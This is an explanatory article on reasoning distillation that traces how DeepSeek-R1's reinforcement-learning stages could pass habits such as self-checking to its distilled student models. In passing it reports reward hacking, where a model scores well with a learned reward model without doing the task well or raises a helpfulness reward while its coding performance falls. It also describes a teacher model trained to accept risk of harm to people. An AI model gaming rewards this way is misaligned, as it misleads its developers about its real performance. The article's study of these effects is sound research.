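# What Students Distilled from Reasoning Models Inherit from the Teacher's Reinforcement Learning

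## Reasoning models, distillation and what it means to trace a behavior

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of thought, often thousands of words, before it gives its answer. Reasoning distillation trains a smaller model on these chains of thought so that it answers in the same way. In the best-known case, DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 along with six smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared during R1's own training. Much of R1's skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes repeated attempts and is rewarded for successful ones. The six smaller models did not go through this training, yet they also write at length, backtrack and check their results. These habits may come from R1's reinforcement learning or from some other part of the process that produced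 the smaller models.

The large model is the teacher and the small one is the student. A trace is one complete chain of thought with its final answer.

### How a reasoning model comes about

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers gradually adjust the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of R1, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but has no fixed habit of answering questions.

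Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) repeats the same exercise on a far smaller set of example answers written by people or other models, and the model learns to imitate those answers.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model produces several answers to a question, a scoring procedure rewards each one, and an update makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. In RL from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines RL with verifiable rewards as replacing that second model with a rule. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) gave a reward of 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the reference and 0 if it did not. It also required programs to pass tests and gave a further reward to answers that kept the reasoning between designated tags.

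DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers, 16 in R1's case. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one of about −0.58. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the right answers and pushes down every token in the wrong ones. Nothing in this arithmetic depends on what the reasoning looks like. If answers that contain a second check come out right more often, checking becomes more common, although nobody asked for it.

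### Reasoning distillation

Distillation is older than reasoning models and takes several forms. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) distinguishes training a student on the teacher's output probabilities, on whole sequences the teacher has generated, and on sequences that include intermediate reasoning steps. R1's students were trained in the third way, on the teacher's text without access to its probabilities.

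The procedure is short. A developer collects questions, has the teacher write traces for them, throws out the traces that fail some test (usually a wrong final answer) and fine-tunes the student on the rest. *HEAL* (2026) states the test formally, as a function that must equal 1 before a trace may enter the training set $\mathcal{D}$. The student then minimizes the next-token cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,\tau)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|\tau|}\log \pi_\theta(\tau_t \mid q,\tau_{<t})$$

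Here $q$ is a question, $\tau$ the teacher's trace for it, $\tau_t$ the token at position $t$, $\tau_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the token. If the teacher wrote "Wait" where the student gave that word a probability of 0.003, the position adds 5.8 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the position adds 0.7.

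The teacher's reward does not appear in the formula, so the teacher's RL can affect the student only by changing which texts the teacher writes. The formula also weights every token equally, so the student learns the teacher's mannerisms along with its steps of algebra.

The student continues the teacher's text during training but only its own text afterwards. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that the student might therefore return to the patterns it had before distillation when it works on new problems. This is one reason why a habit in the teacher's traces doesn't prove that the student has it too.

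### The question as a counterfactual

To say that a habit comes from the teacher's RL is to say what would have happened without it. Keep the questions, the student's base model and the fine-tuning as they were, leave out the teacher's RL stage, and see what changes in the student. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of any training stage in this way for a single model: the behavior of the finished model minus the behavior it would have had if the updates of that stage had not occurred. Distillation adds a second model, and the definition becomes

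$$\Delta = b\big(S[T_{\text{with RL}}]\big) - b\big(S[T_{\text{without RL}}]\big)$$

where $S[T]$ is the student after fine-tuning on the traces of teacher $T$, and $b$ is some measured behavior, such as the number of times "Wait" occurs per answer. A behavior is RL-originated if $\Delta$ is positive, that is, if the student would lack it or show less of it without the teacher's RL. The comparison is between whole models. It cannot establish that RL caused one particular "Wait" in one particular answer.

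Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, ran an experiment like this, although their teachers differed by something other than RL with verifiable rewards. They trained one variant of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people in order to complete a task, and another to avoid that risk. All variants answered the same science questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every variant had answered correctly at least once, took one correct answer to each from each teacher, and fine-tuned identical students on the separate sets of answers. In later tests on workplace dilemmas, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the safe option 59% of the time, compared with 31% for the student of the harm-accepting teacher. Because the questions, the filter and the student model were the same, only the teachers' extra training could explain the difference. The effect was weaker with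 a second family of teachers, and one student model in that group behaved almost the same regardless of its teacher.

The same design is harder to carry out for RL. A teacher without RL solves fewer hard problems, so filtering for correct answers leaves fewer and easier questions in its dataset. Tang and Yen's remedy, keeping only the problems every teacher can solve, would limit the test to those where RL makes the least difference. RL also generates its own training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) stresses that each experience changes the model and therefore its later experiences. Removing an RL stage is thus different from deleting a fixed set of examples. Some of R1's later supervised data came from a model that had already had RL, so researchers have to choose whether "without RL" removes that data too.

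In principle, one can estimate the effect without retraining. Zhang, Du and colleagues derive such an estimate, but their bound on its error grows exponentially with the number of training steps after the stage in question, and they leave open whether the method works for large models.

A partial substitute is to vary the amount of RL. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, saved the answers that teachers gave throughout RL and fine-tuned students on them. Plain fine-tuning on this mixture did worse than fine-tuning on answers from the finished teacher. One reason they suggest is that early answers, even correct ones, may lack behaviors the teacher acquires later. If so, students of early and late checkpoints should differ in just those behaviors.

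### Five possible sources of one "Wait"

A student has to add 47, 38 and 26. It writes that 47 + 38 is 75 and that 26 more makes 101. Then it writes "Wait", notes that 47 + 38 is really 85, and corrects the total to 111. This habit could have come from

- the student's own pretraining;
- the teacher's pretraining;
- the teacher's supervised data and the filtering of its traces;
- the teacher's RL;
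- fine-tuning on long traces, whoever wrote them.

The student may already have had the habit of correcting itself before distillation. People correct themselves in web text, and base models sometimes do too. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Base wrote "Wait" an average of 0.3 times per response on competition mathematics. Distillation would then only have made the habit more frequent. Before distillation, two of R1's students were versions of Qwen specialized in mathematics, and the largest was a Llama model that already had instruction training.

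The teacher may also have learned the behavior in its own pretraining. DeepSeek-AI reports that it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text, but that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. The mathematics and code in the collection had also exposed the model to many reasoning traces before RL began, so a "Wait" in R1's traces could come from those.

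A behavior can also enter more deliberately, through the teacher's supervised data. Before R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand edited traces, called the cold-start data. Annotators had rewritten reasoning in a conversational first person, a language model had rewritten further traces to match, and DeepSeek preferred reasoning that included reflection and verification. DeepSeek attributes the vividness of R1's reasoning mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". Filtering traces for correct answers can also favor reflection and verification, even if nobody edits the traces. Among the traces in which the teacher first writes 75, the filter discards those where it stops at 101, which is wrong, and keeps those where it writes "Wait" and reaches 111.

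RL needs no such examples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling of R1 trained by RL with no prior fine-tuning, used a set of ten reflective words five to seven times as often at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after step 8,000. This is good evidence that RL can produce the habit in a teacher, though part of the surge may come from longer answers. DeepSeek doubled the permitted answer length at about step 8,200, and answers grew sharply longer, which left room for more of every word.

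The last possibility is that any long trace would work. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found that students learn well from traces with local mistakes, provided that the overall structure is coherent. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems still solved 82% of familiar kinds of problem, though none of the reasoning they wrote was valid. A student might therefore learn "Wait" as part of a format, which transcripts of a patient human tutor would have taught equally well. But the content of the traces still matters, because longer traces don't necessarily contain more checking. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compared a model before and after SFT on worked demonstrations, and found that the model's traces grew from about 7,100 tokens to 9,400 while its backtracking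 fell by about 40%.

These sources can act together. The word may come from the student's pretraining, its frequency from the teacher's RL, and its tone from the cold-start editors. Their shares need not add up to the whole.

### Three claims in one sentence

"R1's students learned to double-check from reinforcement learning" contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the student got its habit of checking its work from the teacher. This is wrong if the student checked its work as often before distillation, or would have done so after fine-tuning on long traces from another source. Liu and colleagues trace sentences by comparing the probabilities that the teacher and the original student assign to them. They warn that the student may already have been able to produce a sentence that their method attributes to the teacher.

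Showing that a student got a behavior from its teacher doesn't show that the teacher got it from RL, which only a comparison of teachers can settle. For example, R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1, after the cold-start editing, writes "I" more often. A student that writes "I" may well have got the habit from R1, but R1 probably got it from the editors rather than from RL.

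The remaining claim is that RL created the habit, but it may only have made the habit more frequent. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base by RL with no SFT, and "Wait" rose from 0.3 to 5.7 uses per response. The model already used the word, and RL made it more frequent, but this doesn't show whether RL created the skill of using it well. The base and RL-trained models preferred different next tokens at about 4% of positions, and using the RL model's choices at only those positions gave the base model 90.5% of the accuracy gain from RL. Fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later choices. The quantum field theory study offers similar evidence, since RL left the total amount of backtracking unchanged but moved it toward problems the model could solve. Whether RL "created" double-checking depends largely on whether one means the word, the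 act, or the act at the right moment, and researchers still disagree about whether RL creates new abilities at all.

The definition of an RL-originated behavior includes behaviors that RL created and behaviors that it made more common. The difference matters little for the student, because the behavior is common in the traces either way. It matters more for a developer, because a behavior that the teacher's base model already shows occasionally could be passed to the student without RL, by sampling more traces and selecting them more strictly.

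### What the answer decides

Each source calls for a different remedy. If a student's endless rechecking comes from the teacher's RL, the remedy is to change the teacher's reward. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) includes a case suggesting that this can work but can also lower the student's score. Two Qwen3-8B teachers scored almost the same, 58.98 and 58.92, but one had trained with an extra length penalty and wrote much shorter answers. Its student scored 56.88, while the other teacher's student scored 58.96. These students learned from the teacher's token preferences during their own RL, so the figures may not apply to plain fine-tuning on traces.

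If the problem is which traces survive selection, a better filter costs far less than a new teacher. Correct traces differ in their value as training material, and *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) examines whether part of the reason is what a trace says after it has reached its conclusion. A developer could cut that text and keep the same teacher. Neither a better filter nor a new teacher would help much if the habit came from the student's own pretraining. In that case, the sensible step is to start from a different base model. If long traces as such are responsible, switching from R1 to another teacher that writes long traces would leave the habit in place. The developer would have to change the fine-tuning itself, using shorter traces or traces built differently.

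## How DeepSeek-R1's training reached its students

DeepSeek-R1 is the last in a series of models, and an earlier one generated most of the text its students learned from. The models between the base model and R1 are DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is also a complete reasoning model, and three intermediate checkpoints (saved states of a model in training) called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. R1's RL could influence the students only if it happened before one of these models generated their training data.

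DeepSeek describes the sequence in the current version of *DeepSeek-R1* and in the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Some of the detail comes from peer review. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek responded to reviewers by clarifying, among other things, what kinds of data it had used. DeepSeek announces a public release of its SFT and RL data, but the paper has a placeholder where the data's address should be.

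### From V3-Base to R1-Zero

R1 and R1-Zero both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's web data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. These answers probably did not include long reasoning traces, because V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024 and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September. But they may have included step-by-step solutions, which ordinary chat models also write. DeepSeek says the mathematics and code in the pretraining data enabled V3-Base to generate plausible solutions, which RL could then identify and strengthen.

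DeepSeek partly tested whether RL depends on prior exposure to o1's output by applying it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1. The resulting model scored well above the ordinary instruction-trained version on a mathematics competition, so RL can work without that exposure. This test doesn't rule out a contribution from older chat models, whose answers were already widespread on the web.

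To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a short template instructing V3-Base to write its reasoning first and its answer second, each between its own tags. DeepSeek deliberately left out any instruction to reflect or to follow a particular strategy. It used the rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, and avoided learned reward models at this stage because a model can score well with them without doing the task well.

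The questions for this kind of RL included 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 15,000 logic puzzles and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a rule can't easily check them. The training therefore rewarded whatever helps solve problems with short, checkable answers.

GRPO reinforces a right answer more strongly when few others in its group are right, which is how RL can turn an occasional way of working into a common one. In a group of 16 answers, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 if four are right. If only one is right, it has an advantage of 3.87, and each of the 15 wrong answers has −0.26. If 15 are right, the single wrong answer has −3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every answer's reward equals the group mean, so the question provides no training signal about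 correctness.

The full objective, which training tries to maximize, also limits how fast the model changes:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, and $\rho_i$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for instance, raising a right answer's probability beyond 1.2 times its original value brings no further gain. The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalizes distance from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest model, so over thousands of steps R1-Zero could move far from V3-Base.

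The algorithm may also have affected the length of the traces. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, usually applies the distance penalty at every token, and DeepSeek suggests that this can discourage long answers. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the objective instead. If DeepSeek is right, both the algorithm and the reward contributed to the long traces that the students later imitated.

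### The cold-start data

R1-Zero solved problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages. DeepSeek therefore started again from V3-Base, first fine-tuning it on a few thousand cold-start traces. R1-Zero generated most of the raw material for these traces.

DeepSeek collected several thousand varied questions and had R1-Zero answer each one several times. DeepSeek kept the traces that were readable and reached the right answer. It used a mathematics program to compare expressions and simple rules to catch repetition and mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on V3-Base, then tidied the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question where necessary. R1-Zero's summaries gave only the final answer, so V3 also wrote short solutions showing the main steps. A language model rewrote traces in the conversational voice of human annotators,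 and people checked those rewrites.

Other parts of the cold-start work relied less on R1-Zero. For very easy sums, V3 was prompted with a few worked examples and wrote brief reasoning, so that the model would not reason at length about problems like 1 + 1. For programming, DeepSeek gathered 7,655 problems from two competition sites and had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated tests. It discarded tests that correct submissions failed and selected tests that caught incorrect submissions. Among the methods it explored, DeepSeek also lists prompting models directly for answers with reflection and verification, which would put those habits into the data without any RL.

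Fine-tuning V3-Base on the cold-start data produced Dev1. This checkpoint had not been through RL itself, but it was already a student of RL because it had learned to imitate R1-Zero, which had. Since V3 and annotators edited the data, it is hard to tell which of Dev1's habits came from R1-Zero. A check that R1-Zero discovered may have survived in V3's wording, and an annotator may have added a "Wait" because the passage sounded too stiff.

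### Dev2, the main teacher

DeepSeek next trained Dev1 with the same kind of RL as R1-Zero, plus a reward for keeping to one language, until its performance on reasoning tasks stopped improving. The resulting checkpoint, Dev2, generated the reasoning traces the students were trained on, so their main teacher was Dev2 rather than R1.

RL had thus affected Dev2 both directly and through the cold-start traces, which passed on the effects of R1-Zero's RL. Replacing Dev2 with Dev1 in the counterfactual comparison would therefore measure only what Dev2's own RL added. A habit that R1-Zero had acquired through RL and Dev1 had already copied would appear in both groups of students, so it would wrongly seem unrelated to RL. Removing RL altogether would also require cold-start data from some other source.

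Outside researchers can't easily run even the simpler comparison, because DeepSeek lists R1, R1-Zero and the six students among its released models, but not the Dev checkpoints.

### What the 800,000 samples contain

About 600,000 of the samples are reasoning traces. Dev2 answered each question several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. DeepSeek could check many of these with rules, and it added other questions whose answers V3 judged. V3 was given the question, a reference answer and Dev2's answer, and judged whether the two answers agreed in both reasoning and conclusion. DeepSeek then removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because Dev2's output was sometimes chaotic.

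The students therefore trained on a cleaner set of outputs than the RL-trained Dev2 had produced. If Dev2 often mixed languages and a student seldom does, the filter could explain the difference. If the students lack a habit, that is weak evidence that RL did not create it in the teacher.

Filtering also removed wrong answers. RL penalizes these, but a student never learns that the discarded answers were bad. It sees errors only in traces that still reached a correct answer. Easy questions may also have contributed more traces than hard ones, since Dev2 would have answered them correctly more often. DeepSeek doesn't report whether it limited the number of traces per question.

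In one published example of what survived, the problem is to find the only whole number $n$ that makes a certain minimum sum a whole number. The trace contains a derivation of a simple formula for the sum, then the line "Wait, that seems too simplified", then a recheck of the derivation in five numbered steps. The formula was already correct, and the trace continues to the answer, 12. A student trained on this text learns the expression of doubt along with the algebra, even though the doubt did not change the formula.

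The other 200,000 or so samples cover writing, factual questions, translation, the model's descriptions of itself and similar matters. DeepSeek reused parts of V3's SFT data and added some software-engineering tasks. It prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before answering certain questions, but not for greetings such as "hello". It instructed V3 to write these traces in short paragraphs and a conversational tone, and to begin by considering who the user is and what they need. Annotators checked the results for accuracy.

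V3 had been through its own SFT and RL, so RL also influenced this part of the data. But V3 was following written instructions when it thought aloud. If a student begins a poem by considering what the user wants, it may be imitating behavior that DeepSeek prompted V3 to produce, and the RL that made R1-Zero and Dev2 good at mathematics may have contributed nothing to it.

DeepSeek gives the number and average length of the samples in each domain. Multiplying the two gives each domain's share of the text:

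| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

The four reasoning domains add up to 626,933 samples, somewhat more than the 600,000 reasoning traces DeepSeek reports. The software-engineering tasks may explain the gap if DeepSeek counted them under code.

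General samples make up 22% of the collection but only 6% of its tokens, so a loss that weights every token equally mostly trains students to predict long solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The general samples still matter because, when someone asks a student which company made it or asks it for a poem, they are the training examples closest to the question.

### Seven models, one dataset

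DeepSeek first used the 800,000 samples to train R1 itself. It again started from V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole collection to produce Dev3. Because Dev3 did not continue from Dev2's weights, anything it inherited from Dev2's RL came from training on Dev2's answers.

This makes Dev3 a seventh student, much larger than the other six. It scored slightly higher than Dev2 on the hardest programming problems, so training on the text evidently gave a good deal of skill to a model that had no RL of its own. It helped that Dev3 and Dev2 had the same base model. The six smaller students learned from the same text, but they had different pretraining and far fewer parameters.

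| Student | Starting model | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.00008 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00007 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.00006 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00005 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.00002 |

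The recipe was otherwise the same for all six students. DeepSeek trained each one for two to three epochs, or passes through the data, with a batch size of 64 and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell gradually to a tenth of its initial value. If each batch held 64 samples, one epoch took about 12,600 updates.

DeepSeek found that adding RL after distillation improved the students significantly, but it released students trained without RL to show what distillation could do by itself.

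Differences between the students are harder to interpret because their starting models differed in more than size. The 7B Qwen student started from a model specialized in mathematics, while the similarly sized 8B Llama student started from a general one. DeepSeek chose Llama 3.3 for the 70B student because of its slightly better reasoning, but that model had already been through Meta's instruction training. If the 70B student refuses a request that the 8B student answers, its size, Meta's training and the R1 data are all possible reasons.

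### The RL stage that came too late

Another round of RL on Dev3 produced R1. DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic and added learned reward models for general questions. It used 66,000 questions on helpfulness and another 12,000 on harmlessness. The helpfulness reward depended only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the harmlessness reward covered the reasoning as well.

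According to DeepSeek's detailed account of the dataset, the students' data existed before R1's final RL stage. Dev2 wrote the reasoning traces before Dev3 was trained, and the final RL stage came after Dev3. Its rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness therefore could not have shaped the traces. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) notes that R1 had a dedicated safety reward model in that stage, while no safety-specific training is on record for the students. If the students refuse harmful requests, that behavior more likely comes from V3's SFT data and their own starting models than from R1's safety RL.

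Students also could not have picked up any damage from this last stage through traces written before it. DeepSeek found, for example, that training against the helpfulness model could raise the reward while performance on programming problems fell.

DeepSeek is less careful elsewhere in the paper. Its supplementary section on distillation describes the 800,000 samples as "generated with DeepSeek-R1", and its conclusion calls R1 the teacher that generated them. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeat this description. Taken literally, it would mean the finished R1 wrote the traces, so all of its RL could have influenced the students, including the rewards for helpfulness and safety. A cautious remark in a student's trace might then result from the safety reward.

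The detailed account is more convincing. Both the distillation section and the students' training settings refer to it for how the dataset was built. DeepSeek also used the samples to train Dev3, from which it made R1, so R1 can't have written them unless DeepSeek later produced a second set of the same size, which it never mentions. R1 also can't have written all 800,000, because some came from V3. The looser wording makes sense if "DeepSeek-R1" means the whole project, and in the *Nature* supplement DeepSeek does call Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 intermediate checkpoints of DeepSeek-R1.

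A smaller inconsistency concerns the cold-start data. In a side experiment on the language reward, DeepSeek says that the 7B Qwen student used the same cold-start data as R1, but the training settings mention only the 800,000 samples. If the side remark is accurate for the released student, that model was trained directly on the edited R1-Zero traces. Otherwise, the style of those traces reached it only through Dev2. The editors could have influenced the student either way, but their influence would be stronger and easier to recognize if the student had been trained on their text.

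The table follows the detailed account.

| Stage | Training signal | Could it reach a student? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of V3-Base | Next-token prediction on web pages and e-books, including answers by OpenAI's models | Yes, through the writing of Dev2 and V3 |
| RL of R1-Zero | Correct answers and required format | Yes, through the cold-start traces and then Dev2 |
| Cold-start SFT, giving Dev1 | Imitation of edited traces | Yes, through Dev2 |
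| RL of Dev1, giving Dev2 | Correct answers and a single language | Yes, through about 600,000 traces |
| V3's own SFT and RL | Example answers and rewards | Yes, through V3's samples, edits and judgments |
| Selection of the 800,000 samples | Correctness and readability | Yes, directly |
| SFT on those samples, giving Dev3 | Imitation of the samples | No, since Dev3 wrote none of them |
| Final RL, giving R1 | Correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness | No, unless the finished R1 wrote the traces |

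A "yes" means only that a habit had a way to pass from teacher to student. Editing or filtering could still have removed it, and the student may not have learned everything in its training data.

### How later pipelines differ

Later students often had a closer connection to the finished teacher. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, for example, Qwen3-8B learned from the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, which went through four training stages after pretraining, including RL for reasoning and then general RL. Qwen3-8B skipped the RL and learned by two kinds of distillation. In off-policy distillation, the student imitates text written by the teacher, as R1's students did. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token.

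A common form of on-policy distillation minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_{t}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,\tau_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid q,\tau_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_T$ gives the teacher's probabilities and the student $\pi_\theta$ has written the trace $\tau$ itself. Suppose the student writes that 47 + 38 is 75. If the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6 at the next position and the student gives it 0.01, training moves the student toward the teacher at exactly that point. R1's students could learn to react to a mistake only where Dev2 had happened to make one and the trace had survived the filter.

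This changes what the student can inherit. The student learns from the teacher's response to the student's own mistakes, which reduces the mismatch between training on the teacher's text and later working from its own. It also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to words that don't appear in the training text, so reading that text is no longer enough to establish what the teacher passed on. Because the teacher had completed its general RL stage, preferences from that stage could reach Qwen3-8B, whereas R1's final RL stage came too late to affect its six students.

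DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B combines the two families, with an updated R1 from May 2025 as its teacher and a model from the Qwen3 series as its starting point. If the finished teacher generated the traces, all of its RL could have influenced them. The name alone is weak evidence that it did, because six other students with "R1" in their names were trained on traces that came mostly from Dev2. The Qwen3 starting model adds uncertainty because more output from reasoning models was available for pretraining a base model in 2025 than when V3-Base was trained.

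Research from 2026 has moved further from the single fixed dataset. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, students learn from a teacher during their own RL, so a habit could come from the teacher's RL, the student's RL or both. Other datasets, like that of Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, are drawn from the whole of a teacher's RL. If developers record which checkpoint generated each answer, they can tell whether a habit was already in the traces before a given stage of training began.

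## Methods for telling the possible sources apart

Outside researchers can't look up which checkpoint wrote a given training sample, so they have to infer where the students' habits come from. They can compare a student's sentences with what other models would probably have written in the same place, which takes fairly little compute and works on existing students. They can also train new students that differ in only one respect, which takes more compute but can establish causes.

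### Tracing sentences to a model

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether a student still behaves like its teacher on new problems. The obvious test is to stop the student after every sentence, have the teacher write the next one, and compare the two. That would be very expensive for traces with hundreds of sentences, and it is hard to judge how similar two sentences are. Liu and colleagues therefore let only the distilled student write, and they use the other models to score its text:

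1. The distilled student answers a set of test questions.
2. A program splits each answer into sentences wherever a capital letter follows closing punctuation. Special markers, such as the one that opens the reasoning, count as separate sentences.
3. Three models read the answer: the teacher, the original student (as it was before distillation) and the distilled student. Each gives a probability for every token, given the text before it.
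4. The three models' scores for a sentence determine its label.

A model's score for a sentence $a$ of $n$ tokens is the geometric mean of the token probabilities $p_k$:

$$p(a)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\Big)$$

If a sentence has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, its score is their geometric mean, 0.42. Multiplying the probabilities without taking the root would give long sentences low scores just for being long. Scoring whole sentences also helps when the teacher and student divide text into different tokens.

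Let $p^T$, $p^S$ and $p^D$ be the scores from the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. The rules apply in this order:

1. The sentence is *shared* if no two of the scores differ by more than $\alpha$.
2. Otherwise, it is a *teacher* sentence if $p^T-p^S>\beta$.
3. Otherwise, it is a *student* sentence if $p^S-p^T>\beta$.
4. Otherwise, it is *boosted*: the teacher and the original student roughly agree, but the distilled student's score is different and usually higher.

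The order matters because most shared sentences would also meet the condition for boosted ones. Here are four invented examples with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.15$:

| Sentence | Teacher | Original student | Distilled student | Label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| "So the total is 111." | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | Shared |
| "Wait, 47 + 38 is 85." | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.70 | Teacher |
| "Therefore, 85 + 26 = 111." | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Student |
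| "Let me check the sum." | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.75 | Boosted |

Liu and colleagues showed ten annotators charts of the three scores, asked which differences looked negligible, and set $\alpha$ to the rounded result, 0.1. They chose $\beta$ separately for each student and test, with values from 0.1 to 0.2. For each candidate value, they calculated the proportion of each answer that fell under each label, then picked the value at which the distributions of these proportions overlapped least. Any percentage of teacher sentences therefore depends partly on the threshold, although they report that the differences between correct and wrong answers stayed in the same direction when they varied $\beta$.

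### What tracing found

Liu and colleagues traced three public students: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and LIMO-v2. LIMO-v2 started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and learned from only 800 samples by several teachers. The researchers scored its answers once with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and once with QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. Each student answered every question 16 times on AIME24, a high-school mathematics competition, and 8 times on GPQA-D, a set of graduate-level science questions.

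On average across positions in the answers, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text, so the students did not simply revert to their original behavior on new questions. But this whole share can't be attributed to the teacher, because the teacher and the original student assigned the boosted sentences about equal probability. Some boosting may also come from the sampling, since a model tends to assign high probability to text it has just generated. Even random changes to the original student's weights could therefore produce some boosted sentences.

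Teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer. The original students could not properly produce the marker that opens the reasoning. Many early sentences analyzed the question and planned the solution, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this kind of analysis and planning is characteristic of the teacher.

In the two smaller students, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers on both tests, while boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones. In LIMO-v2, boosted sentences were more common in correct answers, at least in the later parts. Liu and colleagues conclude that distillation can also strengthen student habits that don't help. The student's size may explain the reversal, but LIMO-v2 also had different teachers and very little training data.

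The labels can mislead on long outputs. After about 4,000 tokens, nearly all of the 7B student's sentences received the teacher label, but Liu and colleagues point out that its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, can handle only about 4,000 tokens of context. Beyond that length, the original student may give low probabilities to almost any text, including ordinary algebra, so a teacher label there may reflect only the original student's context limit.

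The scoring can also miss habits that depend on a single word. Suppose a 40-token sentence begins with "Wait", and the teacher gives that word a probability of 0.5 while the original student gives it 0.005. If both give every other token 0.9, their scores for the sentence are 0.89 and 0.79. The difference is just under 0.1, so the sentence can't receive the teacher label at any of the thresholds Liu and colleagues chose, even though the teacher was a hundred times more likely to write "Wait". Scoring the word by itself would reveal this difference.

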